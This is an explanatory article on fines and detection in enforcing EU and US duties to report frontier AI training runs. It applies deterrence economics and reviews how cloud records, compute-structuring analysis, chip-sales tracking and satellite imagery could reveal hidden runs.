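# Fines and detection in enforcing duties to report frontier AI training

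## The duty to report a training run, and what counts as breaking it

A duty to report AI training legally requires a company that trains a very large AI model to tell a public authority about the training, in some cases before it starts. The European Union has such a duty in force. The United States began developing one in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. Both are training-stage duties, which bind a developer while it is still making a model and nobody outside the company can use it.

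The rules cover frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more computation than a legal threshold, often 10^26 operations. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for monitoring such models during development. They argued that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed, so regulators need registration and reporting requirements to see what developers are doing.

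### Training runs and how their size is counted

A large AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers (the parameters) and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the parameters. The developer's computers feed text or other data through the network, compare the output with a target, adjust every parameter slightly, and repeat. A training run is the whole series of these repetitions, from first to last.

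Regulators measure a run by the amount of arithmetic in it. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers in a computer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer developers two ways to estimate the total. The first starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \cdot L \cdot H \cdot U$$

Here N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second. If it runs at half that speed, as the Commission assumes in a worked example, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 56 million chip-hours, or roughly 26,000 chips running for 90 days.

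The second estimate starts from the model, and suits the common type of language model:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter for each token on the forward pass through the network, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more on the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters. Training a small model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/130 of the lowest threshold that matters here.

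Computation is only a stand-in for what a model can do, but it appeals to legislators because the developer has to reserve chips in advance and so knows the figure early. Outsiders know much less. Anyone can buy a product, test it and complain about it, and the EU's AI Act lets companies that build on a model lodge a formal complaint against its maker. A training run has no customers who could do the same. From outside, a data centre used for a large training run looks much like one used to answer chatbot queries or train a dozen small models, and each draws a lot of electricity. The size of the run is recorded in the developer's own logs, and perhaps in those of its cloud provider. The model's abilities may also become clear only late, and the EU's legislators accepted in Recital 111 of the Act that people may understand them better once the model is on the market.

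### Four kinds of duty

The lightest training-stage duty is to notify an authority that a run above the threshold is planned or under way. Registration applies to the company instead of the run and gives the authority a standing list of who trains at this scale. A duty to report internal risks requires more, since the developer must hand over what it has learned about the model, such as the results of its own tests for dangerous capabilities. The heaviest duty is to obey an order to stop. EU law has something close to this, since the Commission can request measures from a developer and, under Article 101 of the AI Act, fine one that fails to comply. But the examples in the Commission's guidelines are mitigation measures and recall from the market, and only a model that has already been released can be recalled.

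All the more demanding duties depend on notification, because an authority cannot question a developer about a training run it does not know about, let alone halt it.

### The European rule

Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure. Article 52 then obliges the provider to notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets this requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met".

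Those last words mean the deadline can fall during training or before it. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects a provider to estimate its total compute before the main pre-training run begins and to notify within two weeks if the estimate passes the threshold. If the estimate falls short, the provider has to keep tracking its actual use and notify when the forecast changes. The notice must include the figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider arrived at it. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. A provider that waited until its count actually passed 10^25 could therefore argue that it had complied, but the argument would be weak because another recital of the Act states that providers are able to know beforehand whether they will pass the threshold.

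A larger uncertainty is who must give the notice. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they are placed on the market. A company that trains a model purely for its own use could therefore plausibly claim that Article 52 does not apply to it. The guidelines refer to developers who train "with a view to placing" a model on the market, so much depends on the company's intention, which is hard to prove.

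If the Commission learns of a model it was not notified about, it may itself designate the model. Since 2 August 2026, it has also had the power to fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### The American rule that lapsed

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for the national defence. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful "dual-use foundation models", and from the owners of very large computing clusters. The Commerce Department began collecting them through a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule (Federal Register, 2024).

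Under that proposal, a company would have to email the bureau every quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to conduct one within six months. The bureau would reply with questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would have to cover the training and its protection against intruders, the ownership of the model's weights (its trained parameters), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to file a better one.

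After a first notification, a company with nothing new to report had to affirm this for seven consecutive quarters. A developer that wanted to hide its next run would therefore have had to send the government a false statement instead of just staying silent. The requirement would not have affected a developer that had never notified the government at all.

The penalty came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, under which a wilful failure to comply carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A $10,000 fine would not deter a company that can use 26,000 chips for three months, so any deterrent lay in the prison term, which required a criminal conviction and proof of wilfulness.

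This was never tested in practice. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### Silence, lateness, understatement and falsehood

A developer can break a reporting duty in four ways, and an authority would need different evidence for each.

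A developer can break the duty by filing no report. The authority must then establish, without the developer's help, that a run took place and that it passed the threshold. It may also have to prove the developer's state of mind, because Article 101 of the EU AI Act requires intention or negligence and the Defense Production Act requires wilfulness.

A developer can also break the duty by filing late. Its report then supplies most of the evidence, and the dispute is over when it knew it had to report. Lateness can be more serious than a clerical fault, because a company that only wanted a few undisturbed months gains nearly as much by filing late as by never filing.

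A developer can understate the computation. This is the least clear-cut of the four breaches, because the correct figure is open to dispute. The EU count covers pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training material that another model has written). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It may leave out safety evaluations, exploratory research, and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one (distillation). Its estimate need only be accurate, in its own best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer could therefore estimate a run of exactly 10^25 FLOP in good faith at 7.7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold, and one that deliberately lowered its estimate would produce the same document. Understatement often results in no report at all, because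 a developer whose own count stays below the threshold has nothing to file.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, think narrow counting rules encourage this. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of its teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. They conclude that the true cost was much greater, but they could not say by how much because DeepSeek had not published the cost of R1. They would have developers count everything a project used, except open resources obtained free from others and work that only reduces risks to society, and submit an itemised report that an auditor can check. A few months later, the Commission took the opposite approach to distillation by exempting parent models, which is close to the loophole they describe. However,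 its guidelines also treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's life, so the exemption might not cover some distilled versions.

Finally, a developer can report the run on time and with the right number but lie about something else, such as its security measures or test results. Article 52 also lets it argue that its model, despite its size, poses no systemic risk, and it could mislead the authority there too. To prove such a lie, the authority must establish the facts behind the statement, but it at least knows which company to ask.

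The term *unreported training* covers failing to report a training run, reporting it late, and understating it, because each leaves the authority without an accurate and timely notice. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for all three. The nature, gravity and duration of the infringement affect only how much the Commission fines within that maximum.

### What a developer gains by not reporting

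Filing the form takes so little work that no developer over the reporting thresholds would break the law to avoid it. The bureau estimated in the Federal Register notice that its rule would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year, and that at most 15 companies were over the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time.

A developer gains by staying silent because it avoids the consequences of reporting. In the EU, a developer that notifies the Commission of a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks continuously from the start of pre-training, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the machines it runs on. Disputing the classification does not suspend these duties. The Commission also publishes a list of such models, subject to trade secrets. Under the American scheme, the developer would have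 had to disclose its plans six months ahead and then answer any questions the bureau asked. The answers were confidential by law, but the bureau called the information "extremely sensitive", and a company might reasonably worry about leaks, since a rival could learn a good deal about its next product from the date and size of a planned run.

A developer may gain money, time or secrecy by not reporting a training run, and how much depends on the company. One that already tests its models thoroughly and guards them well would gain little except secrecy. A company a few weeks behind a competitor could lose far more from a delay to answer an inspector's questions than from the inspection itself. In the Commission's reading, a provider that fails to notify still owes the underlying duties from the day its model met the threshold, so if it is discovered late in the run, it faces penalties for everything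 it left undone since that day.

A developer planning a notifiable run can therefore report it and accept what follows, or say nothing and keep the gain unless it is caught. The authority will catch some silent developers and miss others, and each developer can estimate its own odds of being caught before it decides. The fine needed to make reporting the better choice depends on those odds.

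## How large a fine must be when few violations are found

Economists have a standard method for analysing a choice like the developer's, which they worked out for thieves, polluters and tax evaders. Jeremy Bentham stated its central rule in 1789: the less likely a punishment is, the heavier it must be. The subject then lay almost untouched until the economist Gary Becker gave it mathematical form in 1968. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that article, assumed that people break a law when they expect more utility from doing so than from any other use of their time and money. Utility is an economist's measure of how much a person values an outcome. The expected utility of an offence is

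$$EU = p\,U(Y-f) + (1-p)\,U(Y)$$

where Y is what the offender gets out of the offence, f is the fine, p is the chance of having to pay it, and U converts money into utility. For someone who is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average outcome matters, this comes to Y − pf. The product pf is the expected penalty.

Let g be the gain from silence, the amount by which a developer is better off hiding a training run than reporting it, leaving fines aside. A risk-neutral developer stays silent if g is greater than pf. To make it report, the fine has to satisfy

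$$f > \frac{g}{p}$$

To deter a violation, a fine must exceed the gain from it multiplied by 1/p, where p is the probability that the violator is sanctioned. If p is one in ten, the fine must be more than ten times the gain.

### Three chances and one fine

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by hiding a training run. The authority has a 30% chance of detecting the run, a 60% chance of proving a violation if it detects the run, and a 50% chance of collecting the fine if it proves the violation, since courts overturn penalties and officials drop cases. These numbers are illustrative. The sanction probability is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09, so the fine must exceed $100 million divided by 0.09, or about $1.11 billion. With a fine of $500 million, five times the gain, the expected penalty is only $45 million, and the developer would come out $55 million ahead on average.

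Because the three chances multiply, an authority gains as much from a 10% improvement in proof as from a 10% improvement in detection. An authority that found every hidden run but proved and punished violations at the same rates would still have a sanction probability of only 0.3, so it would need a fine of more than $333 million.

The figure changes if the authority can also take the gain away (disgorgement). The developer then loses both the fine and the gain when it has to pay, and the condition becomes

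$$f > g\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

In the example this is about $1.01 billion. The fine falls by exactly the $100 million that the developer would forfeit. This reduction is modest, and it is possible only if the gain was money, because a developer cannot return a gain such as six undisturbed months.

Delay has a larger effect. If the developer pays three years later and discounts future money at 10% a year, each dollar of the fine costs it only about 75 cents when it decides whether to comply. The $1.11 billion fine must therefore be multiplied by 1.1³, to about $1.48 billion. For a fast-growing company that could earn 30% a year on its money, the fine would have to be about $2.44 billion.

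Many cases end in a settlement, which can make the fines that companies pay look too small. Once the authority has detected the run, the developer faces a 30% chance (0.6 × 0.5) of paying $1.11 billion, an expected fine of $333 million. If a trial would cost each side $10 million, both do better with any settlement between $323 million and $343 million. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) note in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that settlements weaken deterrence somewhat, because a violator settles only if that lowers its expected loss. Here the effect is small, so a settlement of about a third of the full fine can preserve nearly full deterrence, provided that the threat of the full fine is real.

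### Fines that match the harm and fines that cancel the gain

The rule most often quoted in this literature uses harm in place of gain. Polinsky and Shavell derive it as

$$f^{*} = \frac{h}{p}$$

where h is the harm that the violation does to others. The expected fine then equals the harm, and a violator goes ahead only if its gain is larger than the harm. They regard this as the ideal result, because they count the violator's gain as part of social welfare. Their example is a firm that can release a pollutant or pay to have it carried away. If carrying it away costs more than the damage it would do, society is better off with the pollution.

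The rule can produce a fine that fails to deter the developer. If hiding the run does $40 million of harm, the harm-based fine is $444 million, the expected penalty is $40 million, and the developer keeps silent and is $60 million better off. That is the right outcome under this rule, but a legislature that created a reporting duty would probably disagree, since it wanted the reports. Polinsky and Shavell accept that a society that gave no weight to violators' gains would want more, possibly complete, deterrence. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, treated "punishment equal to damage" and "enough punishment to deter" as special cases of one general rule. Under that rule, the punishment should equal the net cost of changing its level by just enough to produce one more crime, which can be above or below the damage.

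Harm is also difficult to use in practice, because a missing report injures nobody directly. It removes an authority's chance to notice a danger and act on it, so the relevant harm is the expected harm. Polinsky and Shavell explain the distinction with the example of a firm that stores chemicals in a substandard tank, which has a 10% chance of rupturing and doing $10 million of damage. The firm has the same incentive whether the state charges it $10 million after a rupture or $1 million for using the tank at all. Penalising the act needs a smaller fine, which more violators can afford, but someone has to calculate the expected harm.

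For a hidden training run, that calculation is close to guesswork, because there is no record of past disasters from which to estimate the added risk. Suppose failing to report the run adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm is $500 million, and with a sanction probability of 0.09 the fine would be about $5.6 billion. If the added chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $5 million and the fine would be about $56 million, too little to deter a developer with $100 million at stake.

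A gain-based fine depends on quantities that are easier to estimate, such as the cost of compliance and the value of a few months' lead. It also still works if the authority overestimates the gain, because the fine is then higher than necessary but the developer still reports and pays nothing. Polinsky and Shavell make this point about penalties for failing to meet a standard in general. If the threat works, nobody bears the sanction, so making it larger adds no social cost. This holds only if the authority makes no mistakes about who has complied.

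Under the harm-based rule, but not the gain-based one, the violator should also cover what the state spends on investigating the violation and collecting the fine. Each cost is divided by the chance, at the time the state incurs it, that the state will recover it. If an investigation costs $5 million and has a 30% chance of ending in a fine, this adds about $17 million to the fine. Enforcement costs therefore affect the size of the fine far less than the chance of being fined does.

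### Replacing inspectors with larger fines

If the developer cares only about pf, the probability of punishment multiplied by the fine, a legislature can halve the probability and double the fine without changing the developer's decision. This saves money, because inspectors cost more than raising a fine. Becker therefore concluded that, with risk-neutral offenders, society should push the probability towards zero and raise the fine to match. In Polinsky and Shavell's version, the best fine equals the violator's entire wealth.

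Governments do not behave this way. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 1989 estimate that monetary sanctions on American corporations averaged 33% of the harm the corporations had caused, though it left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. Governments have good reasons to stop short of the extreme, since a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a violator who faces the maximum fine for every violation has no reason to choose a lesser one. The calculation also relies on assumptions about how developers and authorities behave, some of which fail in ways that change the size of the fine.

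### Attitudes to risk, and misjudged odds

A risk-averse developer would rather pay the average loss for certain than face a small chance of a huge fine, so a smaller fine is enough to deter it. How much smaller depends on the developer's wealth. Economists often model risk aversion by letting utility rise with the logarithm of wealth, so that losing half of one's wealth is equally bad at any level. Under this assumption, a company worth $10 billion would find a 9% chance of a $1.11 billion fine as bad as a certain loss of $105 million, slightly above the $100 million average. For a company worth $1.5 billion, the equivalent certain loss is $172 million. Risk aversion therefore helps the authority mainly with companies that the fine could ruin, and makes almost no difference with the largest ones.

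Some offenders prefer risk. Becker cited studies of seven American felonies in which offences usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment, which in his model means that the offenders preferred risk. A 9% chance of paying $1.11 billion would deter a developer with that preference less than a 30% chance of paying $333 million, although the average is the same. Those studies concerned crimes like burglary and robbery, so they are weak evidence about companies. But managers decide whether to report, and their own stakes differ from the company's. A manager who expects a bonus for an early launch, and expects to leave before any fine is imposed, might take a risk that shareholders would refuse.

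Polinsky and Shavell point out that behaviour depends on the perceived probability of a sanction and the perceived fine, so the authority should choose a fine that makes the product of the two large enough to deter. In the example, a developer that puts the probability at 0.045 would need to face a fine of more than $2.22 billion, while one that puts it at 0.18 would report at $556 million. They say people may misjudge the probability because authorities keep their methods secret, people are poor at assessing probabilities, and those who face enforcement may take a year or more to notice that it has changed. All of these reasons apply to a new reporting duty. Developers would have no past cases on which to base their estimates, and one public prosecution could change those estimates more than an unpublicized increase in the number of inspectors.

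### When the authority fines the wrong company

So far a developer that complies has been safe. In practice an authority can fine a company that broke no rule, for example because it misreads an honest estimate of a run just under the threshold. This weakens deterrence, which may seem odd, since the violators face the same odds as before. The reason is that a developer compares two options, and wrongful fines make compliance worse. If violators have a probability $p_v$ of paying and compliant developers a probability $p_c$, the condition becomes

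$$f > \frac{g}{p_v - p_c}$$

Polinsky and Shavell credit this result to Png (1986). If the authority wrongly fines 2% of compliant developers, the required fine in the example rises from $1.11 billion to about $1.43 billion ($100 million / 0.07). Each compliant developer then faces an expected fine of about $29 million.

A loss of that size would lead some companies to take excessive care, perhaps by keeping their runs well below the threshold or filing reports that the law does not require, and others to train fewer models. Png proposed subsidizing the activity to address the second problem, but a subsidy for frontier AI training is hard to imagine. If compliant firms are risk-averse, that is a reason to lower the fine, because they usually far outnumber violators and all of them bear the risk. This conflicts with the need for a higher fine to deter violations that are rarely found.

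Better evidence can lower the required fine. Suppose a stricter standard of proof ends wrongful fines but reduces the chance of proving a real violation from 0.6 to 0.5. A violator's chance of being fined drops to 0.075, yet the required fine falls from $1.43 billion to $1.33 billion, because the gap between a violator's and a compliant developer's chance of being fined widens from 0.07 to 0.075. A large enough drop in the chance of proving a violation would raise the required fine instead.

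### One multiplier for cases with different odds

A statute normally sets one maximum fine, but the chance of detecting and proving a violation varies from breach to breach. The legal scholar Richard Craswell examined the problem of using a single multiplier in such cases in 1999. The problem is acute for reporting duties because failing to report, reporting late and understating are not equally easy to detect and prove. The table keeps the gain at $100 million and adds invented probabilities for late and understated reports. These reflect that a late report reveals the training run, while an understated count is hard to disprove.

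| Breach | Detection | Proof | Punishment | Sanction probability | Fine must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.09 | $1.11 billion |
| Late report | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | $0.50 billion |
| Understated computation | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.03 | $3.33 billion |

A uniform fine slightly above $1.11 billion would deter developers from failing to report and from reporting late. But the expected penalty for understating computation would still be only about $33 million, so a developer deterred from not reporting could understate its computation instead and keep most of the benefit. The EU's AI Act has this weakness because it sets the same maximum fine for all three breaches.

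The probability of being sanctioned also varies between developers. A developer that rents chips from a cloud company leaves records with a third party, while one that owns its data centres may not. If their sanction probabilities were 0.18 and 0.03, the same $1.11 billion fine would mean expected penalties of $200 million and $33 million, so it would be least effective against the developer that is best at hiding violations. A court could in principle adjust the fine to each violator's odds of being caught, but it would have to estimate those odds after the violation had been discovered. It is simpler to set the fine for the developer least likely to be caught. Under a harm-based rule, this would overcharge developers that are easily caught, but under a gain-based rule it does little damage because those developers would report anyway.

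A larger fine may also make a sanction less likely. Polinsky and Shavell cite work suggesting that high sanctions make juries less willing to convict and lead violators to put more effort into avoiding detection. If a $1.11 billion fine led the developer to hide its run more carefully, cutting the probability of detection from 0.3 to 0.2, the sanction probability would fall to 0.06 and the expected penalty to $67 million. The authority would have to raise the fine to $1.67 billion to restore the original expected penalty, and that could lead to more concealment.

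### Rewarding violators who come forward

An authority can also offer a lower fine to violators who report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added this possibility to the standard model and found two advantages. The authority saves the cost of detecting those who confess, and those who confess bear less risk because they exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one. The discount must be large relative to the full fine, but it need not weaken deterrence. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, the fine is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, so the expected penalty is $100. A violator will confess if the fine for doing so is $99, and anyone considering the violation still expects to pay almost $100. Polinsky and Shavell add a third advantage, that an early report may allow someone to limit the damage, as with a toxic leak.

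Under a duty to report training, that third advantage is the main purpose of the law. But the theory does not carry over directly, because a developer that reports on time has no violation to confess. It pays no fine but still faces the consequences of reporting, and lawmakers can reduce the required fine by making those consequences lighter. In the example, each $10 million reduction in the gain from silence lowers the required fine by $111 million. Keeping the reported plans strictly confidential might achieve some of this reduction with little loss of safety. Dropping the safety duties would also lower the required fine, but it would make the reports less useful.

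The theory applies more directly to a developer that has already missed its deadline. Suppose it is halfway through the run, has gained $50 million and expects another $50 million if it stays silent. Suppose also that the full fine is $1.5 billion and, for simplicity, that the probability of paying it stays at 0.09 throughout. The expected penalty is then $135 million, so staying silent has an expected loss of $85 million. The developer will come forward if the fine for a late report is below $85 million. But if that fine is below $50 million, a developer could plan from the start to stay silent for half the run, confess, and keep the difference. The late fine therefore has to be between $50 million and $85 million.

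In general, the reduced fine for late reporting must be larger than the gain already taken and smaller than the expected penalty minus the gain still to come. Such an amount exists only if the expected penalty exceeds the whole gain, which means the full fine already deters silence. If the full fine is $1.11 billion or less, no such amount exists. A leniency scheme can bring developers back into compliance if they missed the deadline through error or a change of plan, but it cannot make up for a main penalty that is too small.

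Self-reporting cannot replace detection. Polinsky and Shavell observe that a driver who confesses to speeding saves the police little work, since an officer must still wait by the road for other speeders. If an authority stopped looking for hidden training runs because reports were arriving, the chance that a hidden run is sanctioned would fall, and developers would have less reason to report.

### Two formal models from 2026

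Two recent works apply this reasoning to neighbouring problems in the governance of data and AI. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model a company deciding whether to obey India's data protection law. Compliance costs k a year. Defection risks a penalty F and a reputational loss L with probability ρ, which combines the chance that a data breach occurs with the chance that the regulator detects and sanctions it. The company complies when

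$$k < \rho\,(F + L)$$

In their illustrative example, compliance costs 10 crore rupees (100 million), the penalty is 250 crore, the reputational loss is 100 crore, and ρ is 0.15. The expected cost of defection is then 52.5 crore, about five times the cost of compliance, and the company would comply at any ρ above 0.029. They conclude that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the penalty.

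The reputational term is useful. If exposure would also cost the developer in the main example $200 million in lost business, the fine could be lower by that amount, at about $911 million. The conclusion about detection is less general than it sounds, because it depends on a penalty 25 times the cost of compliance. If breaking the rules saved the company 400 crore, even certain punishment would not deter it, because the penalty and reputational loss total 350 crore. A data breach also tends to expose a violation, while an unreported training run may produce no such event.

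Darapaneni and colleagues also calculate how repeated audits raise the chance of detection. An auditor who inspects 8 of 20 controls, and spots 80% of the deficiencies in those inspected, has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and about a 69% chance over three. By the same arithmetic, three independent searches, each with a 30% chance of detecting the hidden run, would raise detection to about 66% and lower the required fine to about $507 million. This result depends heavily on the searches being independent. If the first search failed because the developer had hidden the run well, the second may fail for the same reason.

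In *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026) give a stronger result. They study a competitor that trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. The competitor chooses how many tokens n to take, and the probability of detection d(n) rises with n. If the regulator catches it, the competitor pays a penalty S and has to leave the market. Their first theorem is that, for any price the rival charges, some finite penalty is enough to deter the competitor from taking any tokens.

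The theorem requires the probability of detection to be above zero even for a single token and to rise smoothly with the number of tokens taken. For a competitor that has not yet been caught, the risk of discovery from each further token must also keep increasing. Sen and colleagues place no limit on what the competitor can pay. They treat distillation that nobody can reliably detect as a separate case, in which penalties are not effective, and consider what the rival can do for itself, such as releasing its own cheaper model.

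Under simplifying assumptions about customers and prices, they also give a formula for the size of the penalty. Part of it is the multiplier rule again, which requires a penalty of at least $Mp_1/d(1)$, where M is the size of the market, $p_1$ is the rival's price, and d(1) is the probability of detecting the smallest possible violation. The numerator is a ceiling on what the competitor could earn. If the regulator has one chance in a million of noticing a single stolen token, the penalty must be a million times that ceiling, which is finite but useless in practice. A regulator that tolerates some distillation can set a smaller penalty.

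A reporting duty is similar, because a larger training run uses more chips and electricity and is probably harder to hide. It has an advantage over the distillation case because a legal threshold excludes small runs, so the authority never has to deter the equivalent of one stolen token. The relevant probability is that of finding a run just over the threshold whose owner has tried to hide it.

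## How likely an unreported training run is to be found

Nobody has measured how often authorities find unreported training runs. Calculating a rate requires knowing how many violations were missed as well as how many were found, and neither the American duty, which has ended, nor the European one, which is new, was in force long enough to produce many of either. An estimate has to combine indirect evidence about what an authority could observe if it looked with evidence about how often authorities catch companies that hide other offences.

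The chance of detection is the first of the three chances that make up the probability of a sanction. A run is detected when the authority learns enough about it to open a case against a particular company. How likely this is depends mostly on whose computers the developer uses and whether it ever releases the model.

### Runs on rented computers

A developer that rents chips leaves evidence with its cloud provider. The provider knows how many chips the customer reserved and for how long, because it bills for them, and it tracks network traffic and energy use to keep its equipment running. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers can use such non-confidential information to work out the type of workload and how much computation it involves.

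The bill for rented chips is enough to calculate an upper limit on the computation a customer performed. A customer that rents 26,000 H100 chips for 90 days could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations at peak speed, which is above the American threshold. It is harder to show that the chips were training a model rather than answering chatbot queries. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites a test in which Rahman and Tajdari (2026) identified training with 98.2% accuracy, using the chips' once-a-second readings of their own power and activity. When the testers disguised the hardest workloads, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

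These records help an authority only if someone passes them on. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) notes that American cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or to share that information with the government. Providers probably know something about their largest customers anyway, but CNAS considers this a poor substitute for a reporting system. In November 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips through a data centre in Indonesia (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). The case shows that journalists can uncover a rental of that size, but not how many others they miss.

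### Runs split to stay under a threshold

A developer could also divide a large run across several providers or accounts so that no part looks large enough to report. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks.

In June 2025, RAND, an American policy research institute, studied how cloud providers might detect large runs. It used a game-theoretic model, which works out each side's best choice given what the other side is likely to do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes RAND's example of BLOOM, a language model trained with 5.8 × 10^23 operations. In theory, BLOOM's developers could have disguised the run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Splitting a run of 10^26 the same way would take 10,000 jobs, so splitting becomes more cumbersome as runs grow, provided that someone is counting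 jobs of that size. The 2026 paper also relays the view that detection is difficult if providers do not share information with each other.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, a paper for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, are more optimistic. They start from five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud providers can host frontier training.
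- Providers can record the main figures for every job without reading the customer's code or data.
- Providers can verify who each customer is.
- Providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, with names replaced by identifiers.
- A developer wants its model within about 18 months, because a model that takes three years or more would be out of date when it was finished.

Their method first sorts individual jobs by total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between machines. It classes a job that exceeds all three limits as training, and a job that exceeds only one or two as possible training. Because the aim is to catch fragments, the limit on total operations has to be far below the legal threshold, and they suggest 10^24 for a threshold of 10^26. The method then adds together each customer's suspect jobs that ran one after another, or side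 by side while exchanging a lot of data. If the total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is too high, an inspector examines the customer.

Seferis and Fist argue that this works because a disguise can only add activity. A developer can add fake internet traffic to a training job, but the job still needs all its operations. Splitting the run into pieces and running them one after another doesn't change the total number of operations. If the developer runs the pieces at the same time, it has to keep them synchronized, and in ordinary training each piece sends out data roughly the size of the whole model after every parameter update.

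*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) raises the objection that this defence fails if customers can make training look like other work. Seferis and Fist largely avoid the problem because their method treats any very large job as suspect and makes little attempt to distinguish training from other work. This leads to false alarms. They would set the speed limit so low that a developer staying under it would need three or four years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10^26 operations over three years, the limit is about 2,100 H100 chips running at half speed, and many ordinary AI services need more than that. Seferis and Fist think a few unnecessary inspections would cost little because so few companies can afford frontier training.

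They argue for the method but did not test it on providers' logs. They say the sharing of reports between providers is only partly in place. The sums are also correct only if providers can tell when two accounts belong to the same developer.

They admit that the method would fail in one case, when training is split between sites that exchange almost no data. When they wrote, the relevant experiments involved models of up to a billion parameters on four servers, with about 500 times less communication than normal. The techniques have since improved. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used published results, including those for a 72-billion-parameter model, to simulate runs dispersed over many small sites with household-speed internet connections. He estimates that a developer would need about $31 million of hardware for a dispersed run of 10^25 operations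 and about $3.8 billion for one of 10^26. The larger run would also produce a model only as good as one from a normal run of about 2 × 10^25 operations. Dispersal is therefore a serious problem for the European threshold and a much smaller one for the American threshold, at least until the techniques improve again. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that if they do, physical detection of frontier training could become less effective within a decade.

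### The developer's own data centre

When a developer owns its chips, no cloud provider holds a second set of records, and an authority has to rely on physical traces. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats the visibility of large computing clusters as one of the main reasons to regulate AI through its hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how visible facilities remain as they get smaller.

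Detection begins with chip sales. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the remainder probably has an identifiable owner too, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. A 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs only about 25,000 chips, or one in 800 of the world total. Sales records can show which companies are able to train at this scale, but a company that already owns hundreds of thousands of chips need not buy more to train in secret. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the Commerce Department keep track of American chip sales and that intelligence agencies develop their own ways to monitor computation.

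Satellite images can reveal a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs more cooling equipment than is normal for a building of its size. One with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling unit as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Joshua Clymer's satellite image classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. At their ratio of one kilowatt per chip, a 90-day run of 10^26 operations draws about 26 megawatts, well above that 10-megawatt level. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 over the same period needs a tenth as many chips and draws 2.6 megawatts, so a developer could do it in a building that would probably not be recognised in satellite images.

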